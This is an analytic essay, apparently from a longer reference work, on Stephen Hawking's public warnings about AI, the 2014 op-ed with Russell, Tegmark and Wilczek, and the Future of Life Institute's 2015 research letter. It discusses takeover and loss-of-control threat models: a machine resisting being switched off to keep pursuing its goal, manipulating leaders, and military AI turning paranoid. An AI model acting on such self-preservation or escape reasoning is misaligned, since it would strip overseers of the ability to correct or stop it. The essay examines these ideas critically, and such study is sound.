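AFP also cited a book by Stuart Armstrong, who noted that people had been predicting AI within 15 to 25 years ever since the field began in 1956. In the article this reads as a point against Hawking. But Armstrong is the colleague of Bostrom's who imagined a machine sealing people in concrete coffins to keep them safe, so doubting the predicted dates did not make him less afraid of the outcome.

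The two people who backed Hawking most clearly were an anthropologist and a philosopher, while all four computer scientists had reservations. That split is suggestive, but seven people chosen by two reporters are not a survey. Cohn's doubts about timing do not contradict anything Hawking told the BBC. Ganascia's objection is stronger, because Hawking had given no evidence that a machine would take off on its own. Tucker assumed that a machine can be dangerous only if it has a built-in urge to survive, an assumption Hawking addressed ten months later on Reddit.

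### Earthworms and ants, 2015

In May 2015 Hawking gave a talk at Zeitgeist, a Google conference held outside London. Tegmark (2015) wrote in *Hawking AI speech* that he thought of it as "A Brief History of Intelligence". A transcript posted on a blog as *Making AI Could Be the Biggest and Last Event in Human History* (2021) shows that much of the talk repeated the previous year's op-ed. Hawking added an argument about earthworms and a prediction that computers were "likely to overtake humans in intelligence" at some point in the next hundred years.

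The press made Hawking sound more certain than he was. *Brace yourself, humanity!* (Symons, 2015) quoted him as saying that computers "will overtake humans" within the century, and other outlets ran the same version. He went on to make a more important point, that when computers did overtake people, people would need to ensure that the machines' goals were aligned with their own. In 2001 he had wanted to connect brains to computers so that the two would not be rivals. By 2015 he accepted that the machines would be separate and more able, and he asked what goals they would have.

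He gave his clearest account of that problem on Reddit. Reddit, WIRED and Nokia began collecting questions for him on 27 July 2015 (Hawking, 2015, *Science AMA Series*), and his answers appeared in October. Tegmark (2015) reposted six exchanges about AI in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. The first questioner taught AI and regularly had "The Terminator Conversation" with their class. The teacher believed that software has no motives or malice, and that the danger lies in its ruthless pursuit of a function that people wrote without foreseeing every case.

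Hawking agreed, and said that the media often misrepresented what people like him had said. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote. A superintelligence would be very good at achieving its goals, and people would be in trouble if those goals differed from theirs. He compared people to ants whose anthill is about to be flooded by a hydroelectric project, even though the engineer in charge has nothing against ants. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* reported the answer accurately under a headline that AI could "wipe out humanity".

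Hawking told another questioner, a recent graduate in AI, that he was talking about the future, not current breakthroughs. He said that researchers had no consensus on when human-level AI would arrive, and that nobody should trust anyone who claimed to know for sure that it would or would not come in their lifetime. This fits his May talk, in which he said "likely", but not the newspaper reports, which had printed "will". Asked about jobs, he said that everyone could live in "luxurious leisure" if they shared the wealth that machines produced, but that technology seemed to be increasing inequality instead.

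A biologist then raised a version of Tucker's objection. Living things compete because selection has shaped them to reproduce, the biologist said, so why would a machine that hadn't evolved want to take over anything? Hawking conceded that a designed machine could in principle have any goals. But he cited the computer scientist Steve Omohundro for the idea, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, that a very intelligent machine has reason to survive and acquire resources whatever its goal. For example, a machine told to prove theorems can't prove them if somebody switches it off. So a machine might take resources from people even if it had never evolved and no engineer had given it a survival instinct.

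### The Leverhulme Centre and the last statements

On 19 October 2016 Hawking opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. Its academic director was Huw Price, who had helped to found Rees's centre. According to the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, the new centre had £10 million and brought together researchers from Cambridge, Oxford, Berkeley and Imperial College London. Its first seven projects would cover subjects such as autonomous weapons and the trustworthiness of AI systems. Machine-learning researchers took part from the start. The Cambridge Machine Learning Group's *Zoubin Ghahramani and Adrian Weller involved with the Centre for the Future* (2016) reports that Ghahramani, the deputy director, introduced Hawking's talk.

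Hawking began by joking that people spend a great deal of time studying history, which is "mostly the history of stupidity", so it made a change to study the future of intelligence. He said powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. He recalled that he and a few others had called for more research in 2014, and said he was very glad that someone had been listening. The AI pioneer Margaret Boden, who also spoke, warned of almost the opposite danger, that AI has limitations and people who use it uncritically will run into them.

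In the same speech he said that AI "could develop a will of its own", in conflict with ours. The phrase may be shorthand for goals that differ from human goals, but it sounds like the rebellious robot he had argued against in his answers to Reddit users a year earlier, and newspaper readers had no reason to read it differently.

That December, Hawking warned in the Guardian that AI would extend the loss of jobs "deep into the middle classes". Domain-b's *Stephen Hawking again warns against AI, says it could replace humans* (2017) recalls this warning and reports his November 2017 interview with Wired, in which he feared that AI might replace humans altogether. He reasoned that people already design computer viruses, so someone will design an AI that improves and copies itself. According to Emily Price's *Stephen Hawking Sounds the Alarm on Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he said it would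 be a new form of life that outperforms humans. This danger comes from human recklessness or malice and resembles Rees's worry about the lone fanatic. It is also a second answer to the biologist, since some people may build a machine with a drive to reproduce just because they can.

A few days later, at the Web Summit conference in Lisbon, Hawking said that effective AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilisation, or the worst. "We just don't know," he said (Detrick, 2017, *Stephen Hawking Isn’t Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty or Kill*).

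*Brief Answers to the Big Questions* came out in October 2018, seven months after Hawking died. A publisher's note, reproduced in *Why We Must Ask the Big Questions* (2020), mentions the enormous archive of speeches and other responses that he kept. The chapter on AI, *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, consists largely of older material, including the earthworm, the ants, the snippet about stupidity and long stretches of the op-ed. Some of it seems not to have been his. In 2014 the BBC paraphrased Hawking as fearing "the consequences of creating something that can match or surpass humans", and the chapter repeats those words in the first person. Carpenter's phrase "decently long time" also reappears, credited to unnamed "others", and Hawking adds that he is "not so sure".

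The chapter is weak evidence that Hawking's thinking had changed since 2016, whether he or an editor combined these passages. Mind Matters' *Stephen Hawking and the AI Apocalypse* quotes a review by the science writer Michael Brooks, who called the chapter's remarks on AI "curiously prosaic". In 2015 Hawking had predicted that computers would probably overtake people within a century. The chapter improved the argument by making this prediction depend on whether computers continued to obey Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every eighteen months or two years.

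### The argument beneath the soundbites

Hawking argued that machines can in principle match the human brain, that they could then improve much faster than people do, and that their goals may differ from human goals.

Hawking argued that machine intelligence was possible by comparing computers and human brains to the brain of an earthworm. He thought an earthworm's brain was not qualitatively different from a computer, and that evolution implied it was not qualitatively different from a human brain either. It would follow that a computer can in principle match or outperform a human brain. He did not defend the first premise. The second is doubtful because small changes can add up to a difference in kind, as when water warms gradually and then boils.

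His better argument, which was also closer to his own field, was that no law of physics prevents particles from being organised to perform more advanced computations than the particles in a brain do. Brains show that some arrangements of matter can think, and there is no reason to suppose that evolution found the best one. This establishes that such a machine is possible, but not that engineers will find the right arrangement or that it will be a digital computer. *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence* denies that a digital computer could be such a machine, partly on grounds taken from Roger Penrose, whose mathematics Hawking had used in his early work on black holes.

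Hawking had less support for the step about speed. His evidence was Moore's law, but he gave no reason to think that intelligence grows with computing speed and memory. He put the doubling time at 18 months in 2001, two years in 2015 and 18 months again in the posthumous book. Over a century, the slower rate multiplies computing power by about 10^15 and the faster one by about 10^20. His forecast of a hundred years stayed the same despite this difference, so it can't have depended much on the law.

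Hawking took the separate idea of self-redesign from Good. He told Reddit users that people "may" face an intelligence explosion once AI becomes better than humans at designing AI. He had earlier told the BBC, without qualification, that the machine would take off. In terms of Bostrom's formula, he was assuming, without ever arguing for it, that improvements do not get harder fast enough to cancel the machine's growing ability. Biological evolution is also the wrong comparison for human progress, because people went from stone tools to spacecraft with little genetic change, by passing on what they had learned. In future they would have AI tools to help them.

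Hawking did give a reason, taken from Omohundro, why a machine's goals could lead it to harm people without hating them. His anthill analogy illustrates this well, but nobody designed the engineer in it to care about ants, whereas people will design the machine and can try to make it care about people. To show that harm was probable and not just possible, Hawking needed a reason to think they would fail. He said it might take decades to learn how to make AI beneficial, which is a good reason to start early but is far from a forecast of extinction.

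### What his fame added and what it cost

None of these steps was new in 2014, and Hawking's name did not make the argument stronger, but it gave people a reason to listen. In *Should We Fear Artificial Intelligence?*, Calo reproduced the introduction to a BBC radio programme, which cites the warnings of "serious scientists like Stephen Hawking" before asking how seriously to take the danger. Symons quoted an Economist article that used Hawking's phrase "full" AI and concluded that it would be prudent for societies to plan for it even if it was distant. Cerqui's welcome suggests that the prestige of physics also helped. She had made a similar case for years as an anthropologist, but AFP asked her about it only after a physicist raised it.

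The same prestige made his remarks easy to discount. In *Stephen Hawking*, a tribute dated the day of Hawking's death, Rees (2018) praised him warmly but also complained of "exaggerated attention", a criticism that he and his co-authors repeated in the Royal Society's memoir. Rees also wrote that Hawking sometimes took part in media events where a cause's promoters had written his script, and that he may have been ambivalent about the cause. Rees did not say that any of these events concerned AI. Scientific American's *The Myth of Stephen Hawking* argued more harshly that he had convinced the public that his opinion always mattered, and that this had somewhat hurt his standing among colleagues.

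Journalists often put Hawking's views on AI next to his views on space. The Financial Times opened its 2014 report with machines that could outsmart everyone and a call for colonies on other planets to escape a "near-certainty" of catastrophe. Only later in the report is it clear that this meant a disaster of any kind on Earth over the next 1,000 or 10,000 years. Galeon (2017) combined the Wired remark about AI with overpopulation and a flight from Earth, and added that AI would "soon" become superintelligent. CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, listed AI after hostile aliens among topics "beyond the scope of his expertise". When Hawking's posthumous book appeared, the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* also covered God and nuclear fusion.

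Hawking encouraged this by raising the colonies himself in the Financial Times interview and by comparing the arrival of AI to a text message from an alien civilisation. His book has chapters on aliens, time travel and space colonies before it gets to AI. The combination is also a poor fit, because a colony on Mars would protect humanity against an asteroid or a plague on Earth, but much less against a superintelligence, which could presumably build rockets to reach it.

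In late 2016 Hawking gave humanity about 1,000 years on Earth, and half a year later he cut that to 100, as Fortune (2018) recalled when he died. The change gave people who noticed it some reason to take his 100-year estimate for intelligent computers less seriously too.

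## The 2014 op-ed by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek

Much of what Hawking said about AI in his later talks and last book comes from an article of just over 500 words. It appeared in Britain as Hawking's own, but four people signed it, and writing it was Wilczek's idea.

### How the article came about

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) traces the article to the first meeting of the Future of Life Institute, which about thirty students, professors and others from the Boston area attended at his house on 15 March 2014. The group agreed that biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change deserved attention, but that its first major goal should be to bring AI safety research into the mainstream. Wilczek suggested starting with an op-ed to make the issue harder to ignore. Tegmark recruited Hawking, a fellow physicist, and Russell, whom he did not meet until that June, in a Paris café, after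 the article was out.

The New York Times and many other American newspapers rejected the op-ed in early 2014, despite Hawking's fame and Wilczek's Nobel Prize. Tegmark then posted it through his blog account at the Huffington Post, whose founder, Arianna Huffington, emailed that she was "thrilled to have it" and put it at the top of the front page.

Tegmark told this story three years later and had a stake in the article's success, but an outsider had guessed part of it at the time. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2014) wrote on his blog that The Independent made Hawking look like the front man. He guessed that Tegmark had initiated and written the article, because it was so similar in content and style to an earlier piece by Tegmark. His guess was close, though Tegmark credits Wilczek with the idea and doesn't say who wrote the first draft.

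The article opens with *Transcendence*, a film in which Johnny Depp plays an AI researcher. By Tegmark's dates, the plan for an op-ed predated the film's release by about a month, so the film was only a convenient news peg, although TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control* said it had got Hawking thinking. Opening with a science fiction film was risky, because the signatories were asking readers not to dismiss intelligent machines as science fiction. The critic Scott Foundas, quoted in Electronic Design's *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger*, placed the film in a tradition of technophobic thrillers, some of which now seemed "as quaint as dial-up Internet".

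### The two versions

The American version, *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014), appeared in April, on the weekend the film opened. The Independent published a lightly edited version on 1 May.

| | Huffington Post | The Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | names nobody | begins "Stephen Hawking:" |
| Order of names | Hawking, Tegmark, Russell, Wilczek | Hawking, Russell, Tegmark, Wilczek |
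| Dismissing intelligent machines | "potentially our worst mistake ever" | "potentially our worst mistake in history" |
| Autonomous weapons | one example of a near-term risk | the only near-term risk, with no "for example" |
| The aliens send | a text message | a message |
| The institutes | "small non-profit institutes" | "non-profit institutes" |
| Who should think about the risks | "All of us", and "not only scientists, industrialists and generals" | "All of us" |

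Both versions make the same argument, but two of the cuts matter a little. Cutting "for example" makes weapons look like the only near-term danger, and cutting "small" leaves readers unaware of how few people worked on the long-term danger.

The American version, by Hawking, Tegmark and colleagues (2014), listed Tegmark, the organiser, second and Russell, the only AI specialist, third. The Independent listed the names alphabetically, which kept Hawking first and moved Russell up to second. The newspaper also featured Hawking in its headline, photograph and caption, though its subheading credited "a group of leading scientists".

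The newspaper also seems to have got the name of Tegmark's institute wrong. Haggstrom and Electronic Design both copied it as the "Future Life Institute", though the online article now has the correct name. Hawking went back to the American wording in his endorsement of *Life 3.0*, which Penguin Random House printed among the book's reviews. The endorsement reuses the closing sentence, which mentions scientists, industrialists and generals.

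### Progress, benefits and the nearer dangers

The signatories began with recent progress, giving examples from self-driving cars to Siri. They described these as symptoms of an "IT arms race" driven by large investments and supported by an increasingly mature theory. They gave no figures for the investment and did not say which theory they meant. The journalist Andrew Leonard attacked the examples in Salon. Electronic Design quotes him as saying that such inventions came largely from cheap sensors and fast data-crunching, and that real machine intelligence was hardly closer than it had been twenty years earlier.

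Leonard was probably right about the self-driving cars of 2014, but he was wrong to infer that faster processors and more data would not lead much further. The neural networks that had begun to win image-recognition contests depended on both, and DeepMind soon used such networks to beat the best human players at Go. The op-ed's prediction that its own examples would come to seem minor has held up much better than Leonard's dismissal of them.

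He also tried to reassure readers that machines were "still just doing what they're told to do". This wouldn't reassure anyone worried about the control problem, because the machine in Bostrom's example used up the solar system by following its makers' instructions. Electronic Design's writer recognized this and gave the example of a complex system ordered to "eliminate threats to the Washington, DC, airspace", which could do a great deal of harm without being self-aware.

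The signatories argue that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence, so more intelligence should bring more benefits. They put ending war, disease and poverty at the top of the list. Disease is the best of the three examples, because people often fail to cure an illness only because they don't know how. Greater intelligence would help less with war and poverty, where the obstacle is often a conflict of interests. Wars frequently continue although everyone involved knows how to stop fighting, and poverty persists in countries that could afford to end it.

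The same premise supports the warning. Intelligence powerful enough to abolish disease is also powerful enough to do great damage, so a critic who thinks the op-ed exaggerates the danger by overrating intelligence should expect smaller benefits too. The signatories wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and that it might also be the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". Newspapers often quoted the warning that it might be the last and paid less attention to the condition.

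The signatories next described two dangers that did not require superintelligence. Armed forces were considering weapons that choose their own targets, and the signatories cited calls for a treaty to ban them. AI might also bring both great wealth and great disruption to the economy, a point for which they cited *The Second Machine Age* by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. These are the only risks in the article for which they cited other people's work on the risk itself. Neither is an existential risk by Bostrom's definition, since a country can recover from mass unemployment and people have survived terrible weapons before. These two dangers make the article more believable by showing that AI already raises serious problems, but they are not evidence for the larger danger that follows.

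The signatories linked the two by saying that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, and its long-term impact on whether anyone can. The contrast is memorable but too neat. A faulty autonomous weapon already raises the question of whether anyone can control it. And if people did learn to control a superintelligence, it would matter enormously whether it obeyed a dictator or an elected government.

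### What physics allows

The article's most distinctive argument comes from physics. The signatories wrote that "there are no fundamental limits to what can be achieved", which is false as it stands, because the speed of light and the laws of thermodynamics limit every machine. They then claimed that no physical law rules out a better computer than the brain. This is much easier to defend, and it was also Hawking's better argument that machine intelligence is possible.

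One way to test this is to ask how much computation the laws of heat permit. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. A bit is a unit of information that can be either 0 or 1. Before a computer erases a bit, the memory cell may be in either of two states, and afterwards it is in one known state. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow that reduction in disorder for nothing, so the computer has to release some heat into its surroundings. The least heat it can release is

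E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, E is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A human brain uses roughly 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. The same power would therefore allow

20 / (2.9 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹

erasures a second.

Nobody knows how to count a brain's computations exactly, but a crude estimate is enough here. Suppose a brain has 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 connections each, and every connection is active 40 times a second. That makes 2 × 10¹⁶ events a second, about 350,000 times fewer than the limit allows. Even if each event did as much work as a thousand erasures, the limit would still allow a machine to do 350 times as much as the brain on the same power. A machine could also use more than 20 watts. A data centre that draws 20 megawatts uses a million times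 as much. Landauer's limit also applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased any could in principle get below it.

The numbers support the signatories' claim by a wide margin, but they don't show that 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second would amount to thinking. A computer could use all of them to fill its memory with random digits and wipe it again. In *Ecology of Intelligence*, a talk for the website Edge, Wilczek (2019) gave the group's best argument that the right arrangement of matter would think. Physicists have tested the basic laws of matter at temperatures and densities far more extreme than those in a brain. If the mind comes from matter that obeys those laws, engineers could in principle reproduce everything a brain does. Readers who believe that the mind is more than matter will reject the premise, but most people who think AI is a fantasy don't give that as their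 reason.

None of this lets us predict when such a machine will be built. Nuclear fusion is a useful comparison, because the Sun proves that fusion can release energy, just as the brain proves that matter can think. Physicists have understood the basic reaction since the 1930s and have been trying to build a fusion power station since the 1950s, but they still have not produced a commercial one. Real chips also use far more energy per operation than Landauer's minimum, which leaves engineers plenty of room to improve them but doesn't determine how fast they will.

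The calculation has even less to do with danger, because it does not include the machine's goals. The result is the same for a machine that designs vaccines and one that designs weapons. To argue that a very capable machine would be dangerous as well as possible, the signatories needed a reason why it might act against people, but they gave none in the article. They included neither Bostrom's orthogonality thesis nor his instrumental convergence thesis, and Hawking did not give such a reason until he answered Reddit users the following year.

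### The intelligence explosion and the alien message

The signatories were cautious about the intelligence explosion, an idea they credited to Good. They said only that "an explosive transition is possible" and that it might happen differently than in the film. They then listed what "one can imagine" the resulting machines doing: outsmarting financial markets, inventing more than human researchers, manipulating leaders and developing weapons that people cannot understand.

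The op-ed's phrase "One can imagine" openly marks its predictions as speculation but doesn't support them. Imagining a machine that out-invents human researchers doesn't show how hard each improvement would be, and Bostrom's formula depends on that difficulty. Some predictions also had more support than others. In 2014, trading programs already beat people at some tasks in financial markets, but no program could have manipulated a head of state by conversation. Listing the predictions together makes the less certain ones seem like the next steps in a series.

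People remember the op-ed's comparison with aliens. A superior civilisation sends a text message saying it will arrive in a few decades, and humanity tells the aliens to call when they get here and that "we'll leave the lights on". The signatories thought that people were treating AI in more or less this way. Russell reused the comparison in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In that version, according to TIME's *Stuart Russell*, the aliens send an email giving 30 to 50 years' warning and get an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office.

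The alien analogy works well against the excuse, common at the time, that AI could be ignored because it was decades away. Nobody would ignore aliens because they were decades away, so a long wait alone cannot be a good reason to ignore AI either.

The alien analogy works less well as a description of the problem. The aliens have announced that they are coming, but nobody had comparable assurance that superintelligence would arrive. The aliens are also already superior to us, while AI's superiority is in dispute. Finally, they come from elsewhere. A few months after signing the article, Wilczek (2015) wrote in *Three Observations on Artificial Intelligence* that AI "is not the product of an alien invasion", because it comes out of a particular human culture and reflects that culture's values. He did not mention the op-ed, but the sentence recalls its analogy.

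This last difference changes what people should do. Nobody on Earth could influence what the aliens want, and if they were hostile enough, preparation might be useless. But people design AI, so they can study how it goes wrong, change it or decide not to build it. TIME's profile notes that Russell spent the first half of his career hastening AI's arrival. The analogy exaggerates how certain the danger is and understates how much research could help.

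### The four institutes

The article ends by asking everyone to consider what they can do now. It asked for very little compared with later appeals, and did not call for a law, a pause in development or a particular sum of money. Its practical content was a list of four non-profit institutes. The signatories said that "little serious research" on these issues was going on elsewhere.

Hawking, Russell and Tegmark were advisers to the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which announced the op-ed on its website as the work of its advisers and a Nobel laureate. In his book, Tegmark presents the op-ed as part of the campaign of his Future of Life Institute. Wilczek had proposed the article at that institute's first meeting.

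None of this appears in The Independent's author notes. They list Hawking's physics prize, Russell's textbook, Tegmark's book and Wilczek's Nobel Prize, credentials that make the four sound authoritative. A reader would have taken them for distinguished onlookers who had surveyed the field and picked out the places doing good work. The notes at the end of the American text, as preserved in HuffPost's *Beware of Super Machines* (2014), omit the same connections.

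The claim about research could still be true despite the omission. Tegmark gave much the same account in 2017, writing that a handful of independent thinkers who were not professional AI researchers had done most of the work, and that AI researchers who were worried often kept quiet for fear of seeming alarmist. But he was not a neutral source on that either. The list was also generous to his own institute, which had held its first meeting only about five weeks before the article appeared and so can't have had much serious research to show.

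One extra sentence in the notes would have dealt with the problem. It might even have helped, by showing readers that Hawking and Russell took the danger seriously enough to advise a centre that studied it. Without it, the institutes could cite the article as if it were independent praise. The Future of Humanity Institute told its readers that the "notable scientists" were "citing work done by" the institute, when they had only named it.

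### Wilczek's own views

Wilczek attracted less notice than the other signatories, but he explained his views on AI in a 2015 essay for Edge's annual question, which Rees also answered with his remarks about electronic successors. Wilczek began with the biologist Francis Crick's "astonishing hypothesis" that the mind emerges from matter. If that is true, he argued, all intelligence is machine intelligence, and the natural and artificial kinds differ only in how they are made.

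He conceded that the word "only" understated the difference. A brain uses a huge number of slow, noisy units that fire at the same time, whereas most computers use much faster digital units that work largely one after another. He thought the difference was already blurring, because engineers were building neural networks in silicon and people were becoming more closely attached to their devices. He felt that his laptop, which did some of his mathematics for him, was an extension of himself.

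Wilczek's main fear was military AI, which he thought the most plausible way for powerful AI to go wrong, since armed forces have vast resources, invest heavily in AI and feel they must keep up with one another. He took from David Hume the idea that reason serves the passions, and restated it for machines as "Incentives, not abstract logic, drive behavior." A designer of robot soldiers will want them to be alert to threats and good at fighting. If those qualities go slightly wrong, the robots become paranoid and aggressive, and researchers might find that they had created "armies of powerful, clever, vicious paranoiacs".

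This is a better account of how harm might come about than the op-ed's. Wilczek names the people who would build the dangerous machine, explains why they would want to, and identifies the goal that would go wrong. His account also doesn't require an intelligence explosion. The op-ed has one sentence on such weapons and treats them as a near-term problem, separate from the loss of control. In Wilczek's version the two dangers are the same, because people lose control of the weapon.

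In his 2019 Edge talk he gave a fuller account of the hardware, saying that a transistor performs about ten billion operations a second, while a brain can distinguish only about 40 images a second before a film looks continuous. He called this a gap of a billion or more, but his own figures give 250 million. The comparison is also a poor measure of how much faster a machine would think, because it sets a single switch against the combined work of many neurons. He argued more convincingly that machines correct errors more reliably, take in large amounts of information at once, accept new parts such as an ultraviolet camera, and do not die.

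He thought that brains still had one enormous advantage. A neuron has thousands of connections, compared with perhaps a hundred for a unit on a chip, and brains grow from cells that copy themselves, which engineers could not imitate. Children begin with far more connections than they need and lose many of them as they learn from the world. He therefore did not expect machines to overtake people soon. "That crossover, fortunately, will take decades, if not centuries," he said. The large language models that followed run on conventional chips with no self-copying parts, so the lack of such parts has held machines back less than he expected, although machines that match the full range of human abilities may still need something like them.

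The word "fortunately" matters to Wilczek's argument. He did not believe that anyone could program morality into a machine, because people hardly understand how they learn it themselves. He expected machines to learn it as people do, by dealing with others, during a long period in which many kinds of intelligence would live side by side. When the physicist Seth Lloyd asked whether his main point was that all this would happen, but slowly, Wilczek said yes. His reason for optimism would therefore disappear if the change came quickly. Slow change would not guarantee good behaviour either. Morris's *Frank Wilczek's simple answer to three contentious questions about AI* quotes his essay for the book *Possible Minds*, in which he asked whether an artificial intelligence could be conscious, creative or evil, and said it would be very surprising if the answers were not "Yes, Yes, and Yes".

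Wilczek's signature added a Nobel Prize to the publicity, and CSER introduced him as a Nobel laureate. It also gives some support to the claim about physical law, which a leading theorist of matter is well placed to judge, though that claim needed the least support. He had no special standing on when such machines might arrive or whether they would be dangerous. His signature was also not an independent check, since he had suggested the article to the people who organised it.

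A joint statement also hides differences among those who sign it. Readers of the op-ed could not have known that Wilczek worried most about armies, or that he would later dismiss talk of "us versus them" as the wrong way to think about AI. His essays are more useful than his signature because they give his reasons, some of which can be tested. He did not campaign on the subject as Tegmark did, which may be why so few newspapers asked him about it.

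### Reception

Leonard wrote in Salon that runaway AI was one of the oldest ideas in science fiction, and that the article was notable "entirely" because the warning came from Hawking. Hawking's name largely explains the publicity, but Leonard's assessment of the article overlooks Russell, who had strong professional reasons to want AI to be popular.

Leonard was not the only one to overlook him. TechRadar named all four signatories in its text, but its headline named only Hawking and described a future controlled by Siri, which the signatories had mentioned only as an example of something that better machines would soon outclass. The Huffington Post's headline named nobody, but a blog that reposted the text on 21 May titled it "Beware of Super Machines: Steven Hawking", misspelling his first name. Haggstrom's readers pointed out that the Swedish business newspaper Dagens Industri and the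 satirical paper The Onion had also picked up Hawking's warning. Wei credited all four in *We should take Skynet seriously*, which is named after the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

A writer for Electronic Design, a magazine for engineers, gave the argument more thought than most. He considered whether self-awareness might emerge from a large enough network of logic gates, as a traffic jam emerges from cars and roads, then recognized that the danger did not depend on self-awareness. He agreed with the signatories that people should start asking what they could do.

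Accounts of the wider response differ. The Atlantic remarked that few people seemed to care. Tegmark claims that the article's place on the Huffington Post's front page "triggered a wave of media coverage" that lasted for the rest of the year, as Elon Musk and Bill Gates joined in. Both may be right, since a danger can get heavy coverage without moving readers. But Tegmark's claim about the cause is hard to accept on his word alone. Bostrom's book came out that summer, Musk had a huge audience of his own, and Hawking's BBC interview in December made headlines around the world independently of the op-ed.

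## Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute and its open letters

The 2014 op-ed reached newspaper readers but contained almost no requests for the people building AI. The following winter, Tegmark approached those people directly through the Future of Life Institute. By 2026 the institute had more than 35 full-time staff and paid for political advertising, but it still relied on open letters, the method it had adopted in January 2015.

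Five people founded the institute in 2014. The physicists were Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the University of California, Santa Cruz. Jaan Tallinn, who had already helped found the Cambridge centre, was a programmer. Meia Chita-Tegmark, who is married to Tegmark, studied psychology, and Viktoriya Krakovna was a doctoral student in statistics who later became a researcher at Google DeepMind. Hawking, Rees, Wilczek, Russell and Bostrom joined the board of scientific advisers. The institute had plenty of scientific prestige, but little of it came from AI, and physicists could not bring safety research into the mainstream of that field on their own.

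### The closed meeting in Puerto Rico

The institute held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tallinn funded it, according to CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge, and CSER helped to organise it. The programme, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), lists a scientific organising committee of eleven. Nine worked in AI, including Russell, his co-author Peter Norvig of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and the three founders of DeepMind, which Google had bought the year before. The other two were Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist whose book the op-ed had cited, and Tegmark, the only physicist.

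The organisers admitted no journalists and did not announce the meeting until it was over. Participants could not repeat what others had said without permission. The press had illustrated its coverage of the new Cambridge centre with Terminator pictures, so AI researchers who were worried about the risks had good reason to avoid journalists.

The programme had sessions on economics, the route to human-level AI, the intelligence explosion and the law. Bostrom, Tallinn, Elon Musk and the computer scientist Bart Selman spoke at the session "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", and Vinge was on the panel. The session on law dealt with more ordinary problems, so researchers who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could still find a reason to come. For example, the organisers pointed out that if self-driving cars halved America's 32,000 annual road deaths, their makers would get "16000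 lawsuits" instead of thank-you notes.

No physicist gave any of the listed talks. The group photograph's caption names 79 people, but not Hawking, Rees or Wilczek. Futurism's *What is AI?* reports that most of the AI researchers at the conference guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060. But they had chosen to spend a weekend discussing the subject, so their guesses are a poor guide to the whole field's views.

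### From a warning to a research agenda

On 11 January the institute published the letter that came out of the meeting, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Part of it comes almost word for word from the op-ed, including the line that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence. The letter also repeats the op-ed's hope of ending disease and poverty, but leaves out war.

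Other changes made the letter much milder than the op-ed. The op-ed had described investment in AI as an "arms race", whereas the letter describes it as "a virtuous cycle", in which small improvements earn large sums that pay for more research. The op-ed had warned of humanity's worst mistake and possibly its last great event, but the letter mentions only "potential pitfalls". It doesn't mention aliens, extinction or superintelligence, although the conference had spent a whole session on the intelligence explosion. It comes closest to the control problem with the uncontroversial statement that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

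The letter asks for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and a longer document attached to it explains what that research would be. Russell and Tegmark wrote the document with Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute, which lists this technical agenda among its own work. They divided the technical problems into four kinds, which a self-driving car can illustrate:

- Verification means proving that a system meets its specification, for example that the car's software will always brake for a red light.
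- Validity means checking that the specification is a good one. A car that obeys every written rule may still frighten its passengers if nobody wrote a rule about taking corners gently.
- Security means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system, such as a hacker who takes over the steering.
- Control means that people can still correct the system once it is running, as when a passenger takes the wheel.

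A doctoral student could have started on any of these problems in 2015 without believing in an intelligence explosion. The problems become harder as machines become more capable. For example, a passenger can overrule a car that has no way to resist, but Good explained in 1970 why a cleverer machine might be difficult to switch off. The document presented the op-ed's long-term danger as an extension of ordinary engineering, which the op-ed had not done.

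### Who signed, and whom the newspapers named

Just over 70 people were first signatories, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). They included Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three best-known pioneers of neural networks, are also on the institute's list of prominent signatories. By the time AAAI's journal, AI Magazine, printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), nearly 7,000 people had signed, according to an editor's note.

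The institute's list of prominent names has a very different order from the op-ed's. Russell comes first, Musk 37th, Rees 43rd and Hawking 46th, and Wilczek does not appear. Tegmark signed too, but the institute left him off that list and named him only as the contact for questions.

The institute announced the letter in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), which listed thirteen outlets that had covered it. The newspapers gave more prominence to other signatories. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, a report for technology managers, began its list of signatories with Hawking and described the letter as addressing concerns about AI "developing beyond human control", which is much closer to the op-ed than to anything in the letter.

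Researchers could sign the 2015 letter without expecting a catastrophe. Fortune (2023) counted only two of the three "godfathers" of AI among those who saw it as a potential source of humanity's downfall. The third, LeCun, had also signed the letter. This was consistent, because someone can think AI will never threaten humanity and still want it to work properly.

### Musk's $10 million

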